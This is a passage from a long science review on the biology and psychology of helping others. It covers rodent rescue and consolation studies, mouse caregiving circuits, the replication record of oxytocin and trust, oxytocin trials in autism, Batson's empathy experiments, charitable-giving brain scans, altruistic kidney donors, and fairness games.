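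Some of the older drugs may also have affected other receptors. This can't easily explain all the earlier results, since using viruses to reduce the oxytocin receptor in selected brain regions also impaired bonding. A better test would be to delete the receptor in adult voles that had developed normally. For now, it seems that oxytocin speeds up bonding and makes it more selective, but voles can bond without its usual receptor.

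### Rats that free trapped companions

Helping among adults is harder to interpret than parenting, because the helper may gain something from it. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason shut a rat in a narrow plastic tube and put its cagemate in the surrounding arena. The free rat could open the tube by pushing a door with its head. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats came to open the door regularly. Only 5 of 40 did so in control conditions, such as when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, rats usually opened both tubes and left some of the chocolate for their companion.

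The rats may have freed their trapped cagemates because they wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal's team had tested this by letting the trapped rat out into a separate space, and its cagemate kept opening the door. Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2014 that a rat that had already opened the door for company might keep doing so out of habit. In their experiment, rats that had never been able to join the companion they freed showed little interest in freeing it.

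A drug experiment suggests that rats don't free trapped companions only for company. In 2016, Ben-Ami Bartal's group gave rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The treated rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but did not free a trapped companion. If they had wanted only company, a calming drug should not have stopped them. Untreated rats probably freed the companion because its distress upset them.

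Helping behavior in rodents doesn't show that they want to help. In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) note that a helpful rodent may be trying to stop an alarming signal or prepare for a threat. Rats are also selective about whom they help. In a 2014 study, white rats raised from birth among black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones.

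### Rats that avoid harming others

In 2020, Julen Hernandez-Lallement, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that gave the same amount of food. Once a rat had shown a preference, its preferred lever began to shock a neighbouring rat as well. Many rats then used that lever less, whether or not they knew the neighbour. They still avoided it when it gave twice as much food as the other lever, but not when it gave three times as much.

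Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex makes rats freeze less when another rat is shocked. It also made them less likely to avoid a lever that shocked their neighbour, although they could still switch levers for other reasons. This is good evidence that emotional contagion can lead a rat to spare another rat pain. But if the neighbour's squeals are unpleasant, a rat has a selfish reason to prevent them.

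### Consolation in voles and apes

James Burkett, Larry Young and colleagues studied consolation in prairie voles in 2016. They separated pairs of voles and gave one of each pair mild shocks. When the pair reunited, the unshocked vole groomed its partner more than it did after a separation without shocks. It did not do this for strangers. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) stopped the extra grooming, so oxytocin receptors seem to matter for consolation as well as for bonding in adult voles.

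The vole also became more anxious, so it may have groomed its partner to calm itself. Consoling apes are often less obviously upset. Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen reported in 1979 that chimpanzees that had stayed out of a fight sometimes went up to the loser and kissed or embraced it. The bystander could also have relieved any distress of its own by walking away. But losers sometimes attack bystanders, so friendly contact may also be self-protection.

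Zanna Clay and Frans de Waal found in 2013 that young bonobos that recovered quickly from their own upsets were more likely to comfort others. Bonobos raised by their mothers also consoled others more than orphans did. These findings fit compassion better than relief from personal distress as the main motive, since a distress motive might be expected to make the most easily upset bonobos console the most. However, the study was observational, and mother-reared bonobos may simply have had better social skills.

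The evidence shows that another animal's distress, and not just a wish for company, can motivate rodents to act, but it doesn't show that their motivation is altruistic. The case for compassion is stronger in apes, though researchers have seldom been able to test it by experiment.

### One circuit for pups and stressed adults

In *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors* (2026), Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues tested the idea that helping grew out of parenting. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time grooming stressed adults. General sociability didn't explain the link, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*.

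This correlation could have many causes, so Hong's group looked at the MPOA. Some of its neurons were active both when mice cared for pups and when they groomed stressed adults. The team genetically labelled the neurons active during one behaviour and silenced them during the other. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*, silencing the parenting neurons impaired the grooming of stressed adults, and silencing the neurons active during adult grooming impaired the grooming of pups. A connection from the MPOA to the ventral tegmental area controlled both behaviours, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens during each.

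Silencing either set of neurons impaired the other behaviour, which is strong evidence of a shared circuit. However, both tests measured grooming, so the shared neurons might control grooming or gentle touch rather than a motive to care. The evidence for a shared motive would be more convincing if silencing the neurons active during adult grooming also stopped mice from retrieving pups, since retrieval requires different movements.

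The result also doesn't necessarily conflict with Kohl and colleagues' finding that galanin neurons showed very little activity when mice met adults. Galanin neurons are only some of the cells in the MPOA, and Kohl's team wasn't studying responses to distressed cagemates. The shared neurons may be of another type, or they may respond to adults only when those adults need help.

A shared circuit doesn't show which use came first, since evolution could have produced a general circuit for friendly touch that serves both. The argument that parenting is the older use relies on comparing species. Kuroda and colleagues argue that maternal care evolved once in the ancestors of all living mammals, since every species depends on milk, whereas complex cooperation among adults is far from universal. In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues tested how readily 15 primate species, including humans, provided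 food to others in their group. Species in which animals other than the mother do more of the infant care were more generous. This fits the hypothesis, but with only 15 species, some other difference between them could explain the result.

Stephanie Preston developed the hypothesis as it applies to humans in 2013. If the urge to help comes from pup retrieval, people should respond most strongly to someone who is helpless and distressed, needs help at once, and has a problem they know how to solve. This could explain why someone rushes to pull a stranger's child from a pond but ignores a slower danger to many more people. Other theories predict similar behavior, because immediate danger is also easier to notice and act on.

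### From distress to grooming

Another animal's distress is unpleasant, so it could just as easily make a mouse keep away. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why mice approach instead. They injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't groom itself. A cagemate groomed it and licked the injured spot, but did so less if the injection also contained a local anaesthetic.

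Mice that groomed an injured cagemate seemed to share its stress. Mice that could see, hear and smell the injured cagemate but not touch it had higher levels of a stress hormone than mice that could groom it. A drug that blocks part of the stress response reduced grooming. When a second injured mouse replaced the first, the helper groomed it about as much, so tiredness wasn't why it had stopped grooming the first.

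Geng and colleagues traced the behaviour to vasopressin. Neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, release it in the central amygdala, where cells with the vasopressin receptor V1a then signal to the ventral tegmental area. Mice without this receptor groomed less. When mice could choose between an injured and an uninjured cagemate, normal mice spent more time near the injured one, while mice without the receptor avoided it. The normal mice's preference is hard to explain only as a way to relieve their own distress, because moving to the other end of the enclosure should have brought some relief.

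Activating the amygdala cells made mice groom even uninjured cagemates and perform licking movements when alone. The cells therefore control some of the movements of caregiving, not just a desire to help. Mice also preferred a place where the researchers activated the cells' connection to the ventral tegmental area, and this activation kept their stress hormone low near an injured cagemate. Mice may keep grooming because it feels good and relieves their own stress.

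Mice without oxytocin groomed normally. Like the voles, they may have compensated during development, but blocking oxytocin receptors in the adult amygdala had no clear effect either. Oxytocin may be involved in responses to other kinds of distress. *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons*, a 2026 preprint, reports that oxytocin helps drive mice to groom anaesthetised companions. Vasopressin could also connect comforting with parenting. Kohl and colleagues found that vasopressin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus send signals to the galanin neurons in the MPOA, though neither team tested whether the same vasopressin cells serve both behaviours.

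### What the mouse circuits don't show about people

Hong's group studied mice, so Neuroscience News is stating a hypothesis when it tells readers that seeing someone in pain activates the same ancient circuitry in their brains that protects a baby. Fadok (2026), in *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, notes that human brain scans have linked activity in the amygdala and ventral tegmental area to compassion, but that this doesn't show people have the same circuit. Geng's team also tested mostly males with familiar cagemates, and vasopressin's effects depend strongly on sex and social context.

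Even if people have this circuit, it would explain only some of their helping. A mouse can groom a cagemate without knowing what is wrong, whereas someone who sends money to flood victims abroad has to understand a need they can't see, hear or smell. Fadok suggests that an animal or person might fail to help because they don't notice distress, don't share it, don't turn the feeling into action, or don't find helping rewarding. All four would look like indifference to an observer, although only the first is a failure to understand.

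## Does oxytocin make people more trusting?

Prairie voles without the usual oxytocin receptor still bond with a mate, but more slowly and less selectively. To test whether oxytocin affects how people treat one another, researchers usually give it to them as a nasal spray before a social task. The best-known claim from this work is that oxytocin makes people trust strangers.

### The trust game

Two strangers, an investor and a trustee, each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenter triples whatever he sends. The trustee then decides how much to give back. If the investor sends x and the trustee returns y, they finish with

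investor: 12 − x + y

trustee: 12 + 3x − y.

If the investor sends nothing, both keep 12. If he sends everything, the trustee has 48 and can return half, which leaves each with 24, or keep it all, which leaves the investor with nothing. They play each other only once and anonymously, so a trustee who cares only about money will return nothing.

Researchers treat the amount the investor sends the trustee as a measure of trust, but it also depends on how willing the investor is to take risks and whether he is happy to see the trustee gain.

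In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) gave 58 male students in Zurich a spray of either oxytocin (24 international units) or placebo before they played as investors. The 29 men on oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 monetary units and the 29 on placebo sent 8.1, which the team reported as a 17% increase. Thirteen men on oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with six on placebo.

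Another 61 men faced the same odds, but a random mechanism decided what they got back. Oxytocin didn't change how much they invested, so it hadn't simply made men more willing to take risks. Trustees on oxytocin returned no more than other trustees, and investors on oxytocin didn't expect to get more back. Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that the hormone helps people overcome their dislike of being betrayed. Even if we accept the result, the experiment didn't show that oxytocin makes people care more about a stranger or predict his behaviour differently.

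The statistical evidence was weak. The p-value for the main comparison was .029 on a one-sided test, which counts only an increase in trust as evidence of an effect. A two-sided test would have given about .06, just above the usual threshold of .05.

### Early replications

In *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, McCullough (2013) found only five later experiments that had tested the spray in the trust game. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) then reviewed the wider evidence in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* and concluded that the spray's effect had not replicated well. They also found flaws in how researchers measured oxytocin in blood and, in large samples, no consistent link between trust and variants of the oxytocin receptor gene.

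Other measures of trust had similar problems. In a 2010 study, people on oxytocin were less likely to seal an envelope containing private information before handing it over. The experimenters knew who had received oxytocin and might have treated those people differently. Discover Magazine's *More doubts over the oxytocin and trust theory* describes two replications by Anthony Lane and colleagues in which the experimenters didn't know who had received it, and the effect disappeared. However, almost everyone on placebo sealed the envelope in the original study, while hardly anyone did in the replications, so oxytocin could have reduced sealing only slightly in the replications.

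### The 2020 registered report

Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper, later helped run a much larger test. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) tested 677 men in Belgium and Germany. Some stayed in private cubicles and never met the other players. The rest first sat at a table in groups of eight and could talk. The researchers included this contact because the men in 2005 had also waited together, and because the researchers expected it to strengthen the effect of oxytocin.

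The estimates imply that oxytocin lowered the amount sent by 0.14 units out of 12 after contact and raised it by 0.52 units without contact. The second estimate had a 95% confidence interval of −0.27 to 1.31, so it was compatible with no effect but not with the 1.5-unit difference reported in 2005. Overall, the data were 10 to 20 times as likely if oxytocin had no effect as if it had a general effect.

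The contact condition differed from the original. In 2005 the researchers told men that they would not play against anyone from their own table, while in 2020 the men knew their partner was one of the seven people they had just met. Contact may also have backfired. *Oxytocin and Trust*, an article about the study by Declerck and her co-authors, says that men who had met reported feeling less connected than men who hadn't.

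When the team divided the men by how trusting they had said they were in an earlier questionnaire, the less trusting men stood out. Among those who met nobody, men on oxytocin sent 1.3 units more (p = .039), an increase of about 19%. Among those who had met their partners, men on oxytocin sent about 0.7 units less. The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern and had also looked for effects of risk attitudes, sociability, autistic traits and other factors, so they presented it as a lead to follow up.

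### Two follow-ups that disagree

Kroll's team in Maastricht tested 211 people in a registered report. Oxytocin did not increase trust, and its effect did not depend on how trusting people were to begin with. The team then added data from 321 people in the 2020 study and found that, across all 532, any average effect was too small to interest most researchers.

In August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues published *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, a study of 359 men selected by questionnaire for having little trust in others. They registered their prediction in advance. According to epocrates, each man played a single round with someone he never saw. Men on oxytocin sent about 15% more than men on placebo.

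| | Kroll and colleagues | Vogt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 211 people, not selected for low trust | 359 men selected for low trust |
| Before the game | Discussion in small groups | No contact between players |
| Research team | No authors in common with the 2005 paper | Three of four authors worked on the 2020 study, and one of them also on the 2005 paper |
| Effect of oxytocin | None found | About 15% more money sent |

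The two main results can both be right. Kroll's team had decided beforehand to treat any effect smaller than 0.33 standard deviations as negligible, which is roughly one unit out of 12 if transfers varied about as much as in 2005. A 15% increase among less trusting men would also be about one unit, but if they make up half the population and nobody else responds, the average effect is only half a unit. A reviewer quoted in *Does oxytocin enhance pro-social behaviors?* (Espinosa, 2023) had warned that the limit of 0.33 was rather generous.

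The studies conflict more directly over whether baseline trust matters, and Kroll's null result is weaker evidence on this point. If oxytocin had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in the less trusting half of the population and none in the other half, a study of 211 people, with oxytocin and placebo groups in each half, would detect that difference only about a fifth of the time. A study of 532 people would detect it about two-fifths of the time. Kroll's participants had also talked to one another first, while the 2020 study found the effect only among men who hadn't met.

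Vogt and colleagues made a risky prediction that came true, which is uncommon in research on oxytocin and behaviour. But they based the prediction on their own earlier data, and nobody outside the group has yet repeated the experiment. They also report a 16.9% increase after adding 219 less trusting men from an earlier sample. If those men came from the 2020 study, as seems likely, this isn't independent confirmation, because the hypothesis was based on those men's results.

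It is also unclear why the spray would work only on such men. The least trusting of the 359 participants responded no more strongly than the rest, although the participants may have been too similar for a difference to show. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. Investors' expectations did not measurably change in the 2005 experiment, which counts against the first suggestion.

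The claim that oxytocin increases trust has failed for people in general. It is plausible for distrustful men playing a trust game anonymously, but that needs an independent test.

### Why there were so many false leads

The typical study was far too small. The reviewer quoted by Espinosa put the median effect in meta-analyses of oxytocin at 0.14 standard deviations, before any correction for unpublished results. A study with 29 people in each group, as in 2005, would detect an effect of that size about 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 800 people in each group. A study that small can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is above about 0.5 standard deviations, so any significant result would exaggerate a true effect of 0.14 more than threefold.

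Null results also tended to stay unpublished. In 2016 Lane's group analysed all the oxytocin experiments from their own laboratory, including those they had not managed to publish, and found no reliable overall effect. But a null result from a small study is weak evidence too. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* reports that about 25 of 34 such results from one laboratory's unpublished data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

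When researchers found no average effect, they could still look for one in a subgroup or a particular setting. If oxytocin does nothing and a team tests ten independent moderators at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers continue to report new moderators. PsyPost's *A social bonding hormone boosts cooperation among men interacting with women* describes a study of 50 men. Dolan's *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (2026) describes another 2026 study, which reports that the spray increased donations by people with more childhood adversity. Some of these effects may be real, but each needs the kind of registered follow-up that Vogt's team ran for low trust.

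It is also unclear how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain. Kosfeld and colleagues relied on evidence that similar molecules enter the fluid around the brain after a nasal spray, but that evidence did not include oxytocin itself. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig estimated in 2016 that only about 0.005% of a dose reaches this fluid within an hour. A later experiment with chemically labelled oxytocin found some in the brains of macaques. Even a small fraction could still matter, because the dose is large compared with what the body normally releases.

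Much of the spray enters the blood, so it could also affect behaviour by acting on the rest of the body. Measuring oxytocin in saliva doesn't show how much reached the brain, because the spray drips from the nose into the mouth. If an experiment finds no effect, it may therefore be because oxytocin doesn't affect trust or because too little of it reached the brain.

### Oxytocin and the in-group

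Carsten De Dreu and colleagues proposed that oxytocin makes people favour their own group instead of making them kinder to everyone. In a 2010 experiment they put men into groups of three and gave each man some money. He could keep it, put it into a pool that benefited his own group, or put it into a pool that benefited his group and also took money from a rival group. Men on oxytocin put more into the harmless pool but no more into the harmful one, which suggests that oxytocin increased favouritism without increasing hostility.

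In 2011 the same team reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour people with Dutch names over people with German or Arab names in several tasks, including moral dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. De Dreu's team acknowledged that the evidence that oxytocin made the men favour the Dutch was stronger than the evidence that it made them think worse of foreigners. News reports nonetheless emphasised the idea of a "love hormone" that promotes prejudice.

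Other laboratories have had mixed results. Salomon Israel and colleagues found in 2012 that men on oxytocin gave more to a pool that benefited both groups as well as to one that benefited only their own. Nina Marsh and colleagues reported in 2017 that oxytocin increased donations to refugees as well as to local people in need, though mainly among participants who already had favourable attitudes towards refugees. The hormone may strengthen whatever social leaning a person already has, but that idea could explain almost any result unless researchers measure the leaning and state their prediction beforehand. No one appears to have published a replication of the in-group claim on the scale of the trust studies, so the claim remains weakly supported.

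### Trials in autism

Autism involves repetitive behaviour and difficulties with social communication. There is no established drug treatment for the social difficulties, and researchers hoped that oxytocin might provide one. *The Effect of Intranasal Oxytocin on Social Interaction in Adults and Children* (Fang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 randomised trials in which 733 participants took oxytocin or a placebo for four days to 12 weeks. The average difference in social functioning was 0.05 standard deviations in favour of oxytocin. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 in favour of oxytocin to 0.10 in favour of the placebo, so an average benefit of more than a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

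The analysis left out the largest trial, in which Linmarie Sikich and colleagues (2021) treated 290 children and adolescents for 24 weeks and found no benefit. Including it would have strengthened the negative conclusion.

The doses may have been too low. *Optimal dose of oxytocin to improve social impairments and repetitive behaviors* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2025) pooled 12 trials with 498 participants and also found no significant overall effect on social difficulties. But the trials it classed as using 48 IU a day showed a large benefit of 1.13 standard deviations, and its model predicted even larger benefits at higher doses.

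This is weak evidence for raising the dose. The model's prediction of 4.55 standard deviations at 56 IU a day is far too large to believe, and the one trial above 48 IU found no significant social benefit. Two of the 12 trials tested people with rare genetic syndromes, Prader-Willi and Phelan-McDermid, and another combined oxytocin with probiotics. The two reviews also give different doses for a Chinese trial with one of the better results. Zhang and colleagues list 24 IU twice a day, but Fang and colleagues list 24 IU a day, and the trial's title calls the treatment "infrequent".

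Larger trials at 48 IU a day don't support the idea either. Sikich's trial had that target dose. In a Japanese trial of 103 men, which Fang and colleagues included, social symptoms improved by 0.8 points on 48 IU and by 1.0 on placebo.

Comparing doses within one trial is more informative than comparing separate trials, which differ in more than dose. Fang and colleagues include another Japanese trial that compared doses over 12 weeks. Ratings of overall severity fell by 0.5 points on 16 IU a day, 0.6 on 32 IU and 0.6 on placebo.

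## Why do people pay to help strangers and to punish unfairness?

The oxytocin experiments measured how much money people sent to strangers, but people may have sent it only because they hoped for a profit. To identify altruistic motivation, researchers need situations where selfish and altruistic people would behave differently.

### Elaine and the chance to leave

In 1981 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people help out of compassion or only to end their own distress by varying how easily they could leave. People who help only to end their own distress should help less often when leaving is easy, while compassionate people should help about as often either way.

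Forty-four women watched a student called Elaine receive electric shocks on a monitor. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains that Elaine was fictional, though the women didn't know this, and that she seemed unusually sensitive to the shocks. The experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Some women would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. Some had also learned that Elaine shared their values and interests, which Batson expected to arouse compassion, and the rest had learned that she didn't. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the share who agreed to help:

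| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, few women helped if they could leave. When she seemed similar, most helped whether or not they could leave, which fits compassion better than a wish to relieve their own distress. But each group had only 11 women, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of being able to leave on women who saw Elaine as similar.

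Similarity might also affect more than compassion, so Batson's team ran a second experiment in which they gave women an inactive pill. They told some that it caused warm feelings and others that it caused uneasiness. Women who attributed their warm feelings to the pill tended to conclude that Elaine's suffering mainly made them uneasy, while women who attributed their uneasiness to the pill tended to conclude that her suffering mainly gave them warm feelings. The chance to leave reduced helping only among women who thought they mainly felt uneasy.

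A further objection is that people who leave the room can still remember what they saw. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues led some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. Those who had imagined that person's feelings still tended to help, so a wish to avoid painful memories doesn't explain their behaviour well.

Compassionate people don't always put others first. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, participants could give up some or all of £20 to reduce another person's electric shocks. They kept £12.71 on average, and only one participant paid to prevent a shock completely on more than one of the 20 trials.

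### Whether the helper and the helped feel as one

In 1997, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people help those in whom they see part of themselves, so helping another is partly a way of helping oneself. They asked students to imagine a near-stranger, acquaintance, friend or close relative in trouble, for example after an eviction. The students rated their compassion, said how much they would help and picked a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the person. Once the researchers accounted for this sense of oneness, compassion no longer predicted how much help the students offered.

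Batson's group replied the same year with experiments in which students could offer real help to someone they had just heard about. Compassion predicted helping even after the team controlled for several measures of merging between self and other. This is better evidence than Cialdini's, because people may not know what they would do for someone in an imagined emergency. However, both teams relied on self-reports of feelings that usually occur together, and statistics can't separate such feelings cleanly.

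It is also unclear what oneness means, since a woman who feels at one with Elaine still knows that Elaine is the one being shocked. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* interprets oneness as seeing oneself and the other as members of one group. On that reading, the woman helps because "one of us" is in trouble. She isn't being selfish in the ordinary sense, but she isn't helping entirely for Elaine's sake either.

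Batson's experiments are good evidence that people sometimes help for reasons other than relieving their own distress, but they don't rule out every other self-interested motive.

### Gifts and taxes

Economists distinguish between two motives for giving to charity. A pure altruist wants the charity to have more money and doesn't mind where it comes from. Someone who gives for the "warm glow" enjoys the act of giving. If a pure altruist would have given a food bank $30, but the government taxes her $20 and gives it to the food bank, she should give only $10 more. A warm-glow giver has no such reason to cut her gift, because paying a tax doesn't feel like giving.

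In *Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation*, Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006) scanned 19 people who could earn up to $128. They accepted or refused offers such as losing $2 so that a real charity would receive $5, and gave up an average of $51. The striatum and the ventral tegmental area were active both when people gained money and when they donated. The subgenual area responded more to donating than to earning. This area includes part of the cortex that tracked another person's rewards in Lockwood's learning experiment.

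Moll and colleagues also link the subgenual area to social attachment, partly because it responds when people see their babies or partners, which is a reverse inference. They also report that activity further forward in the prefrontal cortex during costly giving correlated at .87 with self-reported volunteering. That figure is for the peak of the effect in only 19 people, so it is probably higher than the true correlation.

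Moll's experiment couldn't separate pure altruism from warm glow because people always chose whether to give. Harbaugh and colleagues therefore added a tax in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (2007). They gave 19 women $100 each and showed them possible transfers to a local food bank. The women could refuse half of the transfers, and the mandatory half served as the tax.

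Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum rose when the food bank gained money, even when the women had no choice. During transfers they couldn't refuse, ten of the women responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own. These ten later accepted 58% of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, compared with 31% for the other nine. This is evidence for pure altruism, because the women's brain activity during the mandatory transfers predicted how often they chose to give.

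There was also evidence for warm glow. The women reported about 10% more satisfaction with voluntary transfers than with compulsory ones, and parts of their striatum were more active during voluntary transfers. Some of this difference could be due to the women's freedom to refuse bad deals, but part of it remained after Harbaugh and colleagues accounted for the money saved by refusing. The remaining difference may still have little to do with generosity, since earlier studies had found stronger reward responses to outcomes that people bring about themselves. The case for a warm glow of giving would be stronger if the extra activity appeared only when the women gave money away.

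Later studies have had mixed results. *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity* found no average response in the ventral striatum when a charity gained money, although people who enjoyed the charity's gains more showed more activity. *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms* found more activity in the same region in people who donated more (a correlation of .31). Reward activity during giving may therefore be common among generous people but not among people in general.

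Even a strong reward response wouldn't make giving selfish. Parents are pleased when their sick child recovers, but they wanted the recovery, not the pleasure. A scan can show that someone finds another person's gain rewarding, but not whether they gave in order to get that reward.

### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Small gifts in a laboratory may reflect politeness or a wish to look good, so Abigail Marsh and her colleagues at Georgetown University have studied people who gave a kidney to a stranger. These donors go through surgery and pain without payment. In 2017, only 258 of the 5,812 kidney donations by living people in the United States were made without naming a recipient.

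The team's first brain-imaging study, *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), compared 19 donors with 20 other adults. According to Discover's *Seat of Selflessness Found in Brains of Extreme Altruists*, the donors' right amygdala was 8% larger on average and responded more to photographs of fearful faces. Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* reports that donors were also better at recognising fear. Marsh had predicted these differences because people with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern. She proposes that people lie along a "caring continuum" with psychopathy at one end and extraordinary altruism at the other.

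Recognising that someone is afraid is a form of understanding, so donors might simply notice need more often than other people do. A larger study suggests that they also value strangers more. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 altruists. These included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, as well as heroic rescuers, aid workers and other donors. Some participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose how much money to forgo for people at different places on it. The researchers described the choices with

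v = V₀ / (1 + kN),

where v is the amount someone would forgo, V₀ is the amount they would forgo for the closest person, N is social distance and k is how steeply their generosity falls with distance. Suppose two people would each give up $80 for the person closest to them. At a distance of 100, someone with a k of 0.04 would give up $16, and someone with a k of 0.01 would give up $40. The study's estimates imply a gap of about this size, with a k for people who gave to strangers about a quarter of that for ordinary adults.

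Marsh's team also ran a preregistered brain-scanning study of donors to compare two explanations for their generosity. Donors might feel as selfish as anyone but use the TPJ to override that selfishness, or they might value strangers' welfare more than other people do. Activity in the amygdala and the front of the ACC supported the second explanation. Georgetown University's *The Neuroscience Behind Superhuman Acts of Generosity* concludes that donors "sincerely care", which is a stronger claim than brain scans alone can justify.

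Donors may also share others' fear more than others' pain. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* compared people's brain patterns when they awaited pain with their patterns when a stranger awaited it, and found that the two were more similar in donors than in other people. But when researchers asked everyone to empathise, donors' responses to the stranger's actual pain were no different from other people's. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), a preregistered study of 61 donors and 58 other adults, found that donors cared more about harm but did not differ in other moral concerns, such as loyalty, or in their basic values.

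These studies mostly support the view that donors respond strongly to others' fear and value strangers' welfare. But they come from one laboratory, and few repeat an earlier measurement. The 8% difference in amygdala size, for example, comes from 19 donors and needs independent replication.

The donors also selected themselves twice, by giving a kidney and by volunteering for research. Transplant centres screen would-be donors, which could explain why donors reported less personal distress than other adults did. However, heroic rescuers also reported less distress, and nobody had screened them before they acted. Low distress may help people act in an emergency, which fits Batson's view that distress doesn't drive the help that demands the greatest sacrifice.

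Rhoads and colleagues also did not test anyone before their altruistic act, and people may come to see themselves as unselfish because of what they have done. But if self-image explained the results, altruists should also have rated themselves as more empathic, and self-rated empathy did not reliably distinguish them from other adults in this study.

### Dividing money

Economists study fairness with two games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the split, and then neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people usually reject offers below 20 to 25% of the total.

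People also give money away in the dictator game, where nobody can punish them for keeping it all. Christoph Engel pooled hundreds of experimental treatments in 2011 and found that players gave away an average of 28% of the money, though more than a third gave nothing.

Some of this giving is reluctant. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let people divide $10 with someone else, then offered them $9 to leave so that the other person would never know about the game. Eleven of 40 took the $9. A selfish player should have kept the full $10, and someone who cared about the other person should have stayed and shared it. These 11 apparently wanted to avoid disappointing someone or looking mean, which suggests that giving can reflect social pressure as well as compassion.

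### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. If a player gets x and the other gets y, the player's utility, or how good the outcome is for him, is

U = x − α(y − x) when he has less,

U = x − β(x − y) when he has more.

α measures how much he minds being behind and β how much he minds being ahead. The model assumes that β is below 1 and no larger than α. Suppose a proposer offers 2 out of 10 and keeps 8. Accepting gives the responder 2 − α(8 − 2) = 2 − 6α, and refusing gives him zero. He should therefore refuse when α exceeds 1/3. For an offer of 3, accepting is worth 3 − 4α, so he should refuse only when α exceeds 3/4.

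The formula predicts dictators' behaviour less well. Each extra unit a dictator keeps beyond half adds 1 to his payoff and 2 to the gap, so its net value is 1 − 2β. He should therefore keep everything if β is below 1/2 and share equally if it is above 1/2, but many dictators give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt noted that a curved version of the formula could fix this problem. The formula also predicts that no responder with β below 1 would refuse an offer of 8 out of 10, but people in some societies do refuse unusually generous offers.

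A bigger problem for the formula is that people care about intentions as well as outcomes. In 2003, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher limited proposers to two possible offers. When a proposer offered 2 out of 10 but could have offered 5, 44% of responders refused. When his only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% refused. The payoffs from accepting or refusing were the same in both cases, so the formula predicts the same rate of refusal. Responders seem to have inferred the proposer's intentions from what else he could have offered, and used that to decide whether to punish him.

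### The brain's response to an unfair offer

Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people in 2003 as they responded to offers of a share of $10. Participants refused low offers from a person more often than low offers from a computer. Unfair offers activated the anterior insula, especially those from people. The activity was stronger before refusals than before acceptances. The researchers suggested that it reflected a negative emotion such as anger or disgust. That interpretation is another reverse inference, though the link with refusals makes it more plausible.

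Unfair offers also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Sanfey's team thought this region might help people resist the emotion and take the money. If so, disrupting the region should make people reject unfair offers more often.

Daria Knoch and colleagues found the opposite in 2006. They gave 52 men either magnetic stimulation to disrupt the region on the right or left side, or a sham treatment. The men accepted about 45% of the lowest offers (4 Swiss francs out of 20) after stimulation on the right, compared with about 15% after stimulation on the left and 9% after the sham. They still rated these offers as very unfair. The right prefrontal cortex therefore seems to help people act on their sense of fairness when they could earn more by ignoring it. As with compassion, recognising a wrong is partly separate from paying to do something about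 it.

### Why punishment can feel good

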